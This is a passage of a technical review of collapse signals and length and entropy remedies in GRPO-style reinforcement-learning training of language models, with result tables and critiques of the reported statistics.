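| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 28.4 | 21.2 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 34.1 | 35.2 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2025 | 17.7 | 21.7 | 26.9 | 25.1 |

Some of the gains are small. The lead over DAPO on AIME 2024 with the 32B model is less than 1.5 points, within the sampling error of a 30-problem test. The 7B comparison with DAPO also overstates the new methods' advantage, because DAPO did worse than plain GRPO there. But the runs still count as false alarms if they did not deteriorate, and the results agree that they did not. More entropy did not keep helping, and performance declined when the researchers doubled the weight of the bonus in GRPO-S.

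In the full DAPO run, entropy also rose slowly while responses got longer and scores improved. Training with KL-Cov, a remedy for falling entropy, has produced longer and more accurate responses too. In all these cases, the developers had changed the training method to keep entropy up. An unplanned rise in a run with ordinary settings is more suspicious, though no study has counted how often such a rise is harmless.

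### A rule that combines three signals

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a warning rule on runs not used to set its thresholds. He trained Qwen3 agents with GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with at most 50 actions per task. The agents earned a reward for finishing the task and, in some runs, a small extra reward for predicting their next observation.

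The extra reward for prediction ruined training. When every attempt in a group failed the task, the rewards differed almost only in how well the agents had predicted, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled those differences up to full-sized advantages, however small the extra reward was. The agents learned to stay where nothing unexpected happened, so they predicted perfectly but used up all 50 actions without solving the task.

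Entropy fell before these collapses, but it also fell in runs that did not collapse. In one, it dipped to 0.095 while the agent was doing well. In another, it reached 0.094 without a collapse, although the agent ended below the baseline. In a third, it reached 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. Wang therefore required three signs, which could appear at different times:

- entropy has declined;
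- the agent predicts at least 95% of what it observes next;
- episodes last at least 95% of the maximum number of actions.

Length here means actions per task, not tokens per response. Wang chose the thresholds using four collapsed runs, fixed them, and applied the rule once to 14 other runs. The rule flagged all three that collapsed, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, and one of the 11 that did not. That last run later scored 38.6% in a larger test, against a baseline average of about 44%, so the rule may have detected a real but milder problem.

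The rule caught all three collapses, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because a rule that catches only 40% of collapses would still catch three in a row about 6% of the time. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Two of the 11 runs had helped to inspire the rule, which leaves one false alarm in nine independent runs. Five later collapses would have been a useful further test, but Wang did not score them.

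Flagging even one in 11 healthy runs may be too many if collapses are rare. Suppose 5 of every 100 runs collapse and the rule catches all five. It would also flag about nine of the other 95, so nearly two thirds of its alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts someone to read a few responses, but not if it stops the run.

The rule also can't detect a collapse into short answers, because it waits for length to rise. Wang trained an 8B model to predict its next observation through an additional loss instead of a reward, and two of three runs collapsed. The one whose responses he measured was another collapse into short answers, with entropy falling from 0.45 to 0.03 and the text written for each action shrinking from 179 to 36 tokens. Episodes did not settle at the maximum length, so the rule's third condition was not met.

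### How much time a warning leaves

A warning is useful only if there is still time to act. Once success started to decline in Wang's agents, nothing Wang tried restored it, including phasing out the extra reward and changing how GRPO normalized rewards. Phasing out the reward earlier prevented a collapse, and that run finished with a 40.1% success rate. In the collapsed agents, entropy recovered to between 0.39 and 0.52, but the success rate stayed at zero.

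The lead times of 73, 53 and 13 steps are measured to the point after which success stayed at or below 6.5%, not to the start of the decline. In the main 4B run, success began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85, so a warning 13 steps before collapse may come too late. In the runs used to set the thresholds, the combined signs appeared 15 to 30 steps before the decline began, which would leave time to intervene.

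A model that answers a mathematics problem in one response has no equivalent of Wang's episode length. How early token length gives warning has varied widely. In Zhang and colleagues' 4B run, the jump in length came almost 200 steps before the collapse, while in Yu and colleagues' failed Clip-Cov run, responses reached the token limit as accuracy disappeared.

The gradient norm, which measures the size of each update before the optimizer rescales it, can give even less warning. In the search-agent run that Deng, Li and colleagues followed most closely, the norm stayed stable from step 60 to step 120 while correct responses were already becoming less likely. It then rose quickly, but the reward had begun to deteriorate before the norm exploded. Tracking the likelihood of correct responses would have given about 60 steps' more warning in that run.

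The gradient norm can also fall in a failing run. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run in which entropy crashed by step 4 and a very large update followed at step 20. The four responses in each group then became nearly identical, so their advantages vanished and the gradient norm dropped from about 0.15 to 0.003. Someone monitoring only the gradient norm could mistake this for a model that had finished learning.

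Gradient alignment, meaning how closely successive gradients point in the same direction, is no better as an early sign. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) measured it in Qwen3-8B at several learning rates, using GRPO with responses sampled from older weights. At a learning rate just above the stable one, alignment looked normal until it rose sharply around the collapse, after about 320 updates. Alignment can also be high early in a run that does not fail.

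### Reading the two curves together

Accuracy on held-out problems is the most direct check on all these signals. Training reward is a poor substitute. In *Deep Research as Rubric*, it rose from 0.24 to 0.66 over several rounds of training while scores on agent tasks collapsed, and Verma mentions a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps as accuracy fell. The test set must also be large enough to detect the start of a decline. At 50% accuracy, random error has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and 2 with 500. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when he used 500.

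Between accuracy tests, three measurements can narrow down the cause: the length of correct and incorrect responses tracked separately, the share of responses that are truncated, and the amount of repetition in excerpts of equal length. A sharp rise or fall in the gradient norm is a reason to read the responses.

The table lists what each combination of changes in length and entropy has meant in reported runs. It leaves out failures in which one of the two stayed flat, such as template collapse and the search agents whose entropy rose sharply while length stayed constant.

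| Length | Entropy | Healthy runs | Failing runs | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | *GTPO and GRPO-S* after the initial dip; the full DAPO run | DAPO's test of sample-level loss, where overlong responses often contained gibberish | Held-out accuracy, truncated share, length split by correctness, a growing gradient norm |
| Rising | Falling | *DeReason*'s run from a base model, where high-scoring responses kept their length or grew | The GRPO baseline in *I²B-LPO*, where accuracy levelled off and repetition grew; Wang's collapsing agents, if length means actions | Held-out accuracy, repetition in excerpts of equal length |
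| Falling | Rising | No clear case; GSPO shortened responses in one experiment and raised entropy in another | No clear case, though a flatter distribution could end answers too early | Held-out accuracy, share of responses with a final answer |
| Falling | Falling | PPO, GRPO and DAPO in *NGRPO*'s comparison | Certainty rewards in Jin, Zhao and colleagues' runs; Wang's 8B agent with the additional loss | Held-out accuracy with one and with many attempts, repetition, a gradient norm near zero |

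## Remedies that act on length

Changing how the loss is averaged, or lowering the learning rate after a jump in length, addresses a suspected cause of growing responses. Other remedies act on length itself, by changing the reward for long responses or by selecting which responses and problems the policy learns from. Most of these shorten responses, but the harm ranges from no measurable loss of accuracy to a collapse of the run.

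### Responses that reach the limit

A truncated response usually scores as wrong, even if its reasoning is sound. Suppose the limit is 8,192 tokens and two responses follow the same correct argument. The one that finishes after 8,100 tokens gets the reward, and the one that needs 8,300 doesn't. The update then makes nearly the same steps more likely in one response and less likely in the other. *DAPO* calls this reward noise and tests two remedies on Qwen2.5-32B.

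Overlong filtering, which leaves truncated responses out of the loss, added six points on AIME 2024 in the ablation described earlier. The other remedy is a gradual penalty, which the software adds to the reward of 1 or −1 for the answer:

R_length = 0 for up to 16,384 tokens

R_length = (16,384 − |o|)/4,096 from there to the limit of 20,480 tokens

R_length = −1 for anything longer

A correct response of 18,432 tokens receives a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. A correct response that finishes just below the limit receives almost 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. The length penalty added three points.

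According to verl's *Recipe*, the guide to DAPO in the training library that the team used, most of the experiments, including the best one, left out filtering because its effect overlaps with the penalty's. The ablation, however, makes it look as if the final run used both remedies. Despite the overlap, the *DAPO* page in the manual for ms-swift, another library, recommends turning on both. Filtering then removes truncated responses from the loss, so the penalty directly affects only responses that finish in the last 4,096 tokens.

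Filtering helps more when the token limit is lower. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared filtering with a negative reward for truncated responses while training a 7-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA. Filtering clearly helped with limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The benefit faded at 24,000, and at 32,000 filtering could reduce accuracy. *Part I* also reports substantial benefits at 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 the models trained with filtering wrote longer responses than those trained without it.

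The likely reason is that the responses cut off by a short limit differ from those cut off by a long one. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and about 40% of responses hit the limit at first. Accuracy could not exceed 60% until more of them finished, and many of the unfinished ones were probably sound. With a long limit, more of the truncated responses may be stuck in a loop, and those deserve the penalty. *Part I* found that endlessly repetitive text made up a growing share of overlong responses as training went on, at least in instruction-tuned models.

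kalomaze (2026), in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, a blog post for people who train models, objects to filtering altogether. Users of the finished model see every response, including the ones that run on, so leaving those out of training creates no pressure against them. Liu, Yang and colleagues recommend a compromise, which is to penalize truncation in the later stages of training but not in the early ones.

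### Learning only from selected responses

A length penalty does not always stop the growth. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with token-level loss averaging and a reward that favoured shorter correct answers. Responses still grew from about 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 steps.

Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025), in *Sample More to Think Less*, therefore proposed Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO). It samples a larger group of responses, selects a subset S, and sets the advantage of all the others to zero:

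Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ_S)/σ_S if response i is in S, and 0 otherwise

Here μ_S and σ_S are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards within S. The basic version selects the shortest responses. A second selects those with the highest reward per token, and a third selects the shortest but keeps more of them for hard problems than for easy ones.

The researchers trained Phi-4-reasoning on 6,400 mathematics problems with each version and with GRPO, which used eight responses per problem. The average covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

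| Training | AIME 2025 (%) | Mean tokens | Five benchmarks (%) | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 10,900 | 69.2 | 9,500 |
| GRPO | 72.4 | 14,800 | 72.1 | 13,000 |
| GFPO, shortest 6 of 8 | 69.2 | 14,700 | 72.7 | 12,900 |
| GFPO, shortest 4 of 24 | 70.3 | 13,000 | 72.3 | 11,000 |
| GFPO, best 8 of 16 by reward per token | 69.5 | 12,000 | 71.7 | 10,200 |
| GFPO, shortest 4 to 8 of 16 by difficulty | 70.8 | 12,800 | 72.9 | 11,400 |

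Selecting from only eight responses hardly changed response length, so the method needs larger groups and more computing during training. On AIME 2025, the share of responses with at least 20,000 tokens fell from 32% with GRPO to 22% with GFPO. The paper's main figures are larger because they give the reduction as a share of the length that GRPO added. Selecting by reward per token removed 71% of that added length on AIME 2025, but made responses only 19% shorter overall.

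Shrivastava and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between GFPO and GRPO. But AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so a significance test on it can easily miss a real loss of two points. All nine GFPO versions scored below GRPO there, by 1.6 to 3.9 points, or between a fifth and a half of GRPO's gain. The average over five benchmarks shows no such loss. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO lengthened responses from 10,300 to 13,900 tokens while accuracy slipped from 57.7% to 56.7%, so the extra text there was mostly padding. GFPO with the shortest 4 of 24 responses selected scored 59.2% with 11,800 tokens.

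Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, could not reproduce the shortening. They selected the shortest 8 of 16 responses while training two small models, and responses became longer than with DAPO's loss and no selection. They suspect that the selection removes long wrong responses, so the policy never learns to avoid them.

The example group of four responses from the section on averaging shows how this can happen. The correct responses have 500 and 1,000 tokens, the wrong ones have 500 and 4,000, and Φ, the net push towards length, is −3,000. If GFPO selects the three shortest, each correct response has an advantage of +0.71 and the remaining wrong one has −1.41. Φ is then 0.71 × 1,500 − 1.41 × 500, or about +350, so the update favours longer responses.

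Two features of Shrivastava and colleagues' setup could have offset this. Their reward favoured short correct answers, and they kept a KL penalty, which they say the basic version relies on to discourage late tokens. Nohara and colleagues' standard setup had neither feature. Selecting by reward per token also avoids the problem. If a wrong response earns −1, its reward per token is −0.001 at 1,000 tokens and −0.0001 at 10,000, so the longer response ranks higher, stays in the update and is penalised. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the method's larger cuts in length to these penalties.

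### A separate stage for shortening

Fatemi and colleagues shortened responses without adding a length term to the reward. They further trained R1-Distill-Qwen models, which already reasoned at length, on eight problems from the hardest level of the MATH training set. According to their analysis, responses should shorten when a model solves its problems at least occasionally. They used PPO for this phase because GRPO stalled once the model solved all eight problems every time, which reduced the advantages to zero.

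| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |
| Average | 57.0 → 58.4 | 6,848 → 3,119 | 71.6 → 72.1 | 5,249 → 3,149 |

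The average accuracy rises only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions on science and engineering. Both models lost accuracy on all three mathematics tests, with the smaller model's average across them falling from 62.4% to 60.1% and the larger model's from 78.5% to 76.7%. The losses on AIME are well within sampling error, but the 3.2-point loss on MATH500 is not, since its standard error is about 1.2 points, based on 2,000 responses before and after training.

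That may be an acceptable tradeoff for responses less than half as long. The retrained model was also less sensitive to the method of choosing tokens. When both models always took the most likely token, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 70% on MATH500 and the retrained one 81%.

Song and Zheng (2025), in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, use GRPO for both stages of a method they call ConciseR. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for accuracy on 59,000 problems, with a higher upper clipping limit, dynamic sampling and an entropy bonus. In the shorter second stage, they added a bonus for brevity, but only when all 32 responses to a problem were correct:

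R = 1 + λ(1 − |o|/L_max)

L_max is the limit of 3,072 tokens. If any response in the group is wrong, the bonus is removed and the reward depends only on correctness. Responses became 20% to 23% shorter on five mathematics benchmarks, and average accuracy rose from 55.3% to 56.1%. Most of that gain comes from the 40 questions of AMC 2023, while accuracy on MATH500 stayed at 83.0%. The reduction in length is smaller than Fatemi and colleagues', but the responses had much less room to shrink.

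Song and Zheng set λ to 0.000002. In theory, the value makes no difference when every response in a group is correct, because the rewards then differ only in the bonus, and λ cancels when GRPO normalizes them. But software adds a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, so a tiny λ weakens the pressure toward shorter responses. If lengths have a standard deviation of 300 tokens and the constant is 0.000001, a response 300 tokens shorter than average gets an advantage of 0.16 instead of 1.

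This could explain a failure that Song and Zheng describe. In earlier attempts, they rewarded responses for being short relative to others in the group, and the model began to leave its reasoning empty and guess. One of the failed rewards, like the one that worked, applied only to all-correct groups and fell linearly with length. The two give exactly the same advantages after normalization, so the difference may lie in how strongly each pushed toward shorter responses once the constant is included. Song and Zheng don't test this.

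### Answers that are too short or too long

Nohara and colleagues varied the strength of several length penalties to find out how accuracy depends on length. They trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on DAPO's mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem, a limit of 16,000 tokens and one update per batch. One of the penalties, ALP (Adaptive Length Penalty), is stronger on easy problems:

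R = c − β |o| max(a, 1/N)

Here c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and a is the share of the N responses that are correct. With β = 0.0001, a 5,000-token response loses 0.5 on a problem the model always solves and 0.25 on one it solves half the time. Another penalty, RLOO-LP, applies only to correct responses and depends on their length relative to other correct responses to the same problem.

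In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, which reached 24.7% with ALP at about 6,600 tokens and 19.5% without a penalty at more than 12,000. Doubling the token limit in testing did not remove the pattern, so truncation doesn't explain it. Comparing policies gives better evidence than comparing one model's right and wrong answers, because every policy was tested on the same problems.

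Responses that are too short fail differently from those that are too long. Nohara and colleagues looked at the most common answer among a model's responses to a problem, and at "mode leakage", the share of responses that give any other answer. If the most common answer is 12 and five of ten responses give it, the leakage is 50%. Policies with very short responses often had high leakage and a wrong most common answer. Policies with very long responses had the right most common answer on more problems than any others, but more of their individual responses gave a different answer. A team that takes a majority vote over many responses could therefore prefer longer responses than a team that samples only one.

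No single length is best, either. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, accuracy kept rising with length for two of the three models. Qwen3-1.7B went from 27.4% to 35.6% across the range of lengths. A penalty tuned on easier problems could cut reasoning that harder ones need.

### How a length penalty can break a run

Fixed length penalties often shorten useful reasoning along with padding. In *Step-GRPO* (2026), accuracy fell from about 82% to 74% as a fixed penalty made responses shorter. The paper's method, which penalizes redundancy relative to the other responses in the group, cut length from about 9,000 to 4,000 tokens while accuracy stayed near 82%. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also reports lower accuracy with a penalty on the whole response than with one that targets individual steps.

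Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, ran the most direct test of whether penalties cause collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps, using 16 responses per problem and, apart from a reward for correct formatting, this reward:

R = c + 0.3 c (1 − |o|/L) − β(1 − c)(1 − |o|/L)

L is the maximum length. The middle term is a bonus for short correct answers, and β sets how much length matters in wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and, in brackets, the mean number of tokens. The model started at 88.8% (5,553).

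| Run | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, first seed | 88.6 (4,678) | 87.0 (2,977) | 84.4 (2,255) |
| β = 0, second seed | 87.8 (2,778) | 67.8 (970) | 59.6 (591) |
| β = 0.01 | 87.8 (2,879) | 65.4 (1,005) | 65.8 (901) |
| β = 0.05 | 88.0 (3,366) | 62.8 (832) | 61.8 (991) |
| β = 0.10 | 86.8 (3,874) | 82.8 (1,812) | 66.2 (1,453) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that penalizing the length of wrong answers makes collapse almost inevitable, even at β = 0.01. The evidence is weak, because one of the two runs with β = 0 also collapsed. If half of all runs collapsed regardless of β, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three runs with a positive β collapsed. The paper's analysis also assumes a penalty that grows with length, but the last term of the formula, as printed, penalizes short wrong answers most and so favours long ones.

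The second run with β = 0 is more informative, because a bonus for short correct answers was enough to ruin it. The reason may be GRPO's normalization, which in an all-correct group of two gives the shorter response an advantage of +1 and the longer −1, whether they differ by 1,000 tokens or by one. In a group of 16, advantages can't exceed √15, or about 3.9, although Lee and colleagues describe them as growing without bound when lengths converge. But the pressure to shorten responses never eases, however short they become. The same effect ruined Wang's household agents.

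Lee and colleagues' ACOER gives the bonus only to correct responses, measures length against a moving average, and lowers the bonus's weight when accuracy drops. It shortened responses on MATH500 by 62% with accuracy close to the original model's. But Lee and colleagues kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight in groups where every response is correct, as in ConciseR. Lowering the weight therefore helps mainly in groups with both right and wrong answers. Omitting the division, as Dr. GRPO does, would let the pressure to shorten responses weaken as the differences in length shrink.

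A training run with a length penalty can fail for reasons other than the penalty. One of Nohara and colleagues' ALP runs failed after a spike in the mismatch between sampling and training probabilities, but succeeded when they restarted it with the same settings.

### Whether a penalty leaves the cause in place

If responses grow because of a fault in the training, a length penalty may hide the growth without fixing the fault. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the change in loss averaging discussed earlier as its first remedy for growing length. It recommends penalties on overlong responses only for a different problem, in which the model is rewarded for repetitive nonsense.

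*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) describes a cause of length growth that a penalty would not remove. The researchers examined problems that the model already solved every time when GRPO training began. These problems produce no advantages, so their own rewards could not lengthen the responses. Yet on easy test problems, responses grew and words such as "wait" and "however" became more frequent. The researchers propose that training on hard problems makes these words more likely everywhere, because the model uses the same weights for all problems, and that each such word tends to start another stretch of reasoning. A penalty on easy problems would counteract this tendency, but training on hard ones would keep reinforcing it. The finding still supports aiming the penalty at easy problems, as ALP and ConciseR do, because the extra reasoning may be useful on hard ones.

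Sometimes the reward causes responses to grow longer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model was rewarded for both its answer and the quality of its reasoning steps. Its responses grew without limit unless a length penalty kept them stable. Under plain GRPO, responses in the same experiment shrank to almost nothing, and a length penalty would have encouraged even shorter responses.

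A penalty also makes the length curve less useful as a warning. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the β = 0 run that later collapsed had a mean length of 2,778 tokens and an accuracy of 87.8% at step 400. The run that did not collapse had a similar mean length, 2,571 tokens, and the same accuracy at step 1,000. The run that collapsed had reached that length in less than half as many steps, but its accuracy had not yet begun to fall.

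## Remedies that control entropy

Most methods for controlling entropy aim to stop it from falling, because entropy collapse is the more common problem. These methods push entropy up, and a setting that prevents collapse in one run can make entropy climb in another, sometimes along with response length. Methods that measure entropy during training and adjust how strongly they raise it are safer, but only some can actively lower it. Nearly all the evidence comes from runs in which entropy was falling.

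### Raising the upper clipping limit

Clip-Higher, one of DAPO's changes to GRPO, raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.0100 in a correct response can then rise to 0.0128 before it is clipped, instead of 0.0120. This raises entropy because the higher limit matters mainly for rare tokens.

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with several other remedies on DAPO's mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, in percent. OPEFO is the paper's own method.

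| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 updates per batch | 45.5 | 44.8 |
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Clip-Higher | 49.8 | 49.1 |
| Entropy bonus, weight 0.01 | 47.8 | 48.0 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 50.3 |
| OPEFO | 52.4 | 51.9 |

(For Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on Qwen3-4B-Base, the paper prints averages of 48.9 and 49.2, but its scores on the individual benchmarks average 50.3 for both.)

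On the 7B model, Clip-Higher slowed the collapse but left entropy oscillating. It beat GRPO with eight updates per batch by more than four points on both models. GRPO with a single update per batch did slightly better than Clip-Higher, even though its entropy on the 7B model fell to nearly zero. The single-update runs used a learning rate 2.8 times as high, so the comparison is confounded, but it gives little reason to attribute Clip-Higher's gain to the extra entropy. Clip-Higher has no effect in single-update training, because clipping never occurs there.

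### Restraining a few tokens

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, follow from the covariance law. They give each sampled token a score, which is its share of the covariance between log-probability and advantage:

(ln p − mean of ln p) × (A − mean of A)

Tokens with high scores do the most to lower entropy. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but adds a KL penalty that holds their probabilities near their old values.

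Suppose the mean log-probability is −0.3 and the mean advantage is zero. A token with probability 0.99 in a correct response with advantage 1 scores 0.29, while a token with probability 0.001 in a wrong response with advantage −1 scores 6.6. A log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall far below it, so the highest scores tend to go to rare tokens in wrong responses. Restraining the updates on those tokens keeps unusual continuations from disappearing.

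In Cui and colleagues' own experiments with Qwen2.5 models, KL-Cov produced longer and more accurate responses than GRPO. KL-Cov also did better in later comparisons on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but by very different margins. Xu and colleagues found that it beat GRPO with eight updates by 5.0 points and GRPO with one update by 0.4. In Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning*, KL-Cov averaged 51.9% on seven benchmarks and GRPO averaged 50.3%.

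Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, found almost no benefit from KL-Cov or Clip-Cov. Dr. GRPO averaged 44.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 44.5% for KL-Cov and 43.0% for Clip-Cov. Their training setup already had an upper clipping limit of 0.28, which may have reduced the benefit of adding either remedy.

Neither method adjusts to the level of entropy, so neither weakens once entropy has recovered. Clip-Cov also doesn't guarantee stability, as Yu and colleagues' failed run showed.

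### Why a plain entropy bonus can explode

The oldest remedy adds the mean token entropy to the training objective, multiplied by a weight β. Robotics and game-playing systems have long used such a bonus successfully. In language models, the useful range of weights is narrow and differs between setups:

- Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two weights. A weight of 0.001 had almost no effect on entropy, while 0.005 made it explode by step 40.
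- Xu and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 on the same model. Entropy and response length both shot up, but only after about 400 steps.
- Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, used 0.002 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Entropy began to fluctuate wildly after about 175 steps, and the test score stopped improving at around the same time.

Jiang and colleagues examined what their model wrote for a competition problem after its entropy exploded. Before training, a few sensible words held nearly all the probability for the first token. After the explosion, the probability was spread almost evenly across the vocabulary, and meaningless tokens ranked near the top. Entropy was high at almost every position, and the text no longer made sense.

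One cause is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the policy gives its preferred token a probability of 0.97. Entropy is 0.13 nats if the other 3% goes to one sensible alternative, but 0.48 nats if it is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. The entropy bonus is therefore more than three times as large for nonsense as for a real alternative. A robot that chooses among a handful of movements can't increase its entropy this way.

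Shen derives a bound on how much reward the bonus can cost. Part of it is

λ (T ln V − ln M)

where λ is the weight on a response's total entropy, T the maximum response length, V the size of the vocabulary and M the number of optimal responses. The possible loss grows with length and vocabulary, and with the rarity of good answers. The bound is too loose to predict anything, however. With λ = 0.002, 3,072 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000 and few optimal responses, it comes to about 73, although a correct answer is worth only 1.

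In Shen's simulation with 100,000 possible actions, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty also builds up along the response, because one odd token makes another more likely. This fits the results from their model whose entropy exploded, though they didn't test it by varying response length.

### Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens

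Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, narrows the entropy bonus in two ways. At each position, it computes entropy over only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. Within each response, it counts only the positions where this entropy is highest. These positions often hold words such as "then" or "once", which set the direction of the reasoning.

SIREN also has a target. Instead of rewarding entropy without limit, it subtracts

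β (H − H₀)²

from the objective, where H is the mean entropy at the selected positions and H₀ is its value at the start of training. The penalty pushes entropy up when it is below H₀ and down when it is above, and the push gets stronger with distance.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SIREN averaged 46.1% on single attempts, compared with 44.5% for a plain bonus of weight 0.001. A majority vote over many attempts showed a larger gain, from 49.2% to 54.6%. Jiang and colleagues then removed one part at a time:

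| Version | Single attempts (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SIREN | 46.1 | 54.6 |
| Entropy over the whole vocabulary | 43.1 | 49.2 |
| All positions counted | 44.0 | 48.9 |
| No target | 30.6 | 44.3 |
| Target only | 43.6 | 52.3 |

Without the target, entropy rose far too high even at a weight of 0.0001, so restricting the bonus to plausible tokens was not enough to prevent this.

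One possible reason is that the set of plausible tokens can grow. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the set must cover at least 92% of the probability. It then contains the first token and one of the others. If the bonus makes those two equally likely by lowering one logit as much as it raises the other, the excluded token's probability rises from 5% to about 11%. The set now covers only 89%, so it must include the third token, and the bonus then applies to all three.

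Shen's AEnt restricts the bonus less tightly, keeping the most likely two thirds or three quarters of the vocabulary, depending on the setup. Two thirds of 150,000 tokens is 100,000, so the highest possible entropy falls only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats. The adjustable weight is probably more important. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AEnt's target range for entropy is 0.15 to 0.24 nats. At 0.05 nats, the weight rises by 0.0002 per step. Above 0.24 nats, it falls, but never below 0.0006, so AEnt can weaken the bonus but can't make it push entropy down.

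| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0 | 61.6 |
| Plain entropy bonus | 45.2 | 62.5 |
| AEnt | 46.8 | 64.4 |

These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. AEnt's responses were slightly longer than GRPO's from the middle of training onward. Shen suggests that a less certain model tends to keep writing.

Shen also ran AEnt with a constant weight on the entropy bonus. Entropy and response length rose sharply together, and the model repeated patterns of reasoning without scoring any higher. The bonus had clearly caused both increases. Adjusting its weight through feedback prevented them and gave similar accuracy with shorter responses.

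### Balancing the updates

OPEFO (On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization) adds no bonus. For each sampled token, Xu and colleagues estimate how much its update will raise or lower entropy. If I is the sum of the expected increases in a batch and D the sum of the decreases, they compute

λ = (D − I)/(D + I)

The method then multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. If the entropy-lowering effects sum to D = 6 and the entropy-raising effects to I = 4, λ is 0.2 and both sums become 4.8, so the estimated net change in entropy is zero.

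In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run, λ averaged only 0.001. The two kinds of update almost cancelled, as in the earlier three-token example, but a tiny imbalance repeated at every step was enough to make entropy collapse. This near-balance also helps explain why remedies overshoot, since a small constant push can reverse the fall in entropy and then keep it rising.

With OPEFO, entropy stayed steady and responses kept getting longer, while responses under GRPO stopped growing after about 200 steps. Average accuracy was about two points higher than with single-update GRPO on both models. Xu and colleagues also report that a fixed λ of 0.001 improves on single-update GRPO, but the row they compare it with repeats the scores of eight-update GRPO. The fixed λ scored 49.8%, below the correct single-update figure of 50.1%, so any benefit seems to depend on recalculating λ for each batch.

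More entropy didn't always help the model solve more problems. With 32 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, OPEFO solved 62.4% of the problems at least once, compared with 59.8% for eight-update GRPO, 57.7% for Clip-Higher and 50.1% for the plain bonus.

In principle, OPEFO can also restrain rising entropy, because λ turns negative when the increases outweigh the decreases. But λ stayed positive throughout the run, so the experiment didn't test this. The method is designed to keep entropy unchanged, so it wouldn't bring entropy back down after a rise.

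### Steering towards a target

*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets a fixed entropy target of 0.3 nats. When the batch's mean entropy is below the target, the method multiplies the loss on the most surprising 10% of tokens in correct responses by 1.1. A second version also multiplies the loss on the most surprising 10% of tokens in wrong responses by 0.9. Once entropy reaches the target, training returns to ordinary GRPO. Jin and colleagues also use a target when they reweight positive advantages, but they change the weight of all tokens in correct responses.

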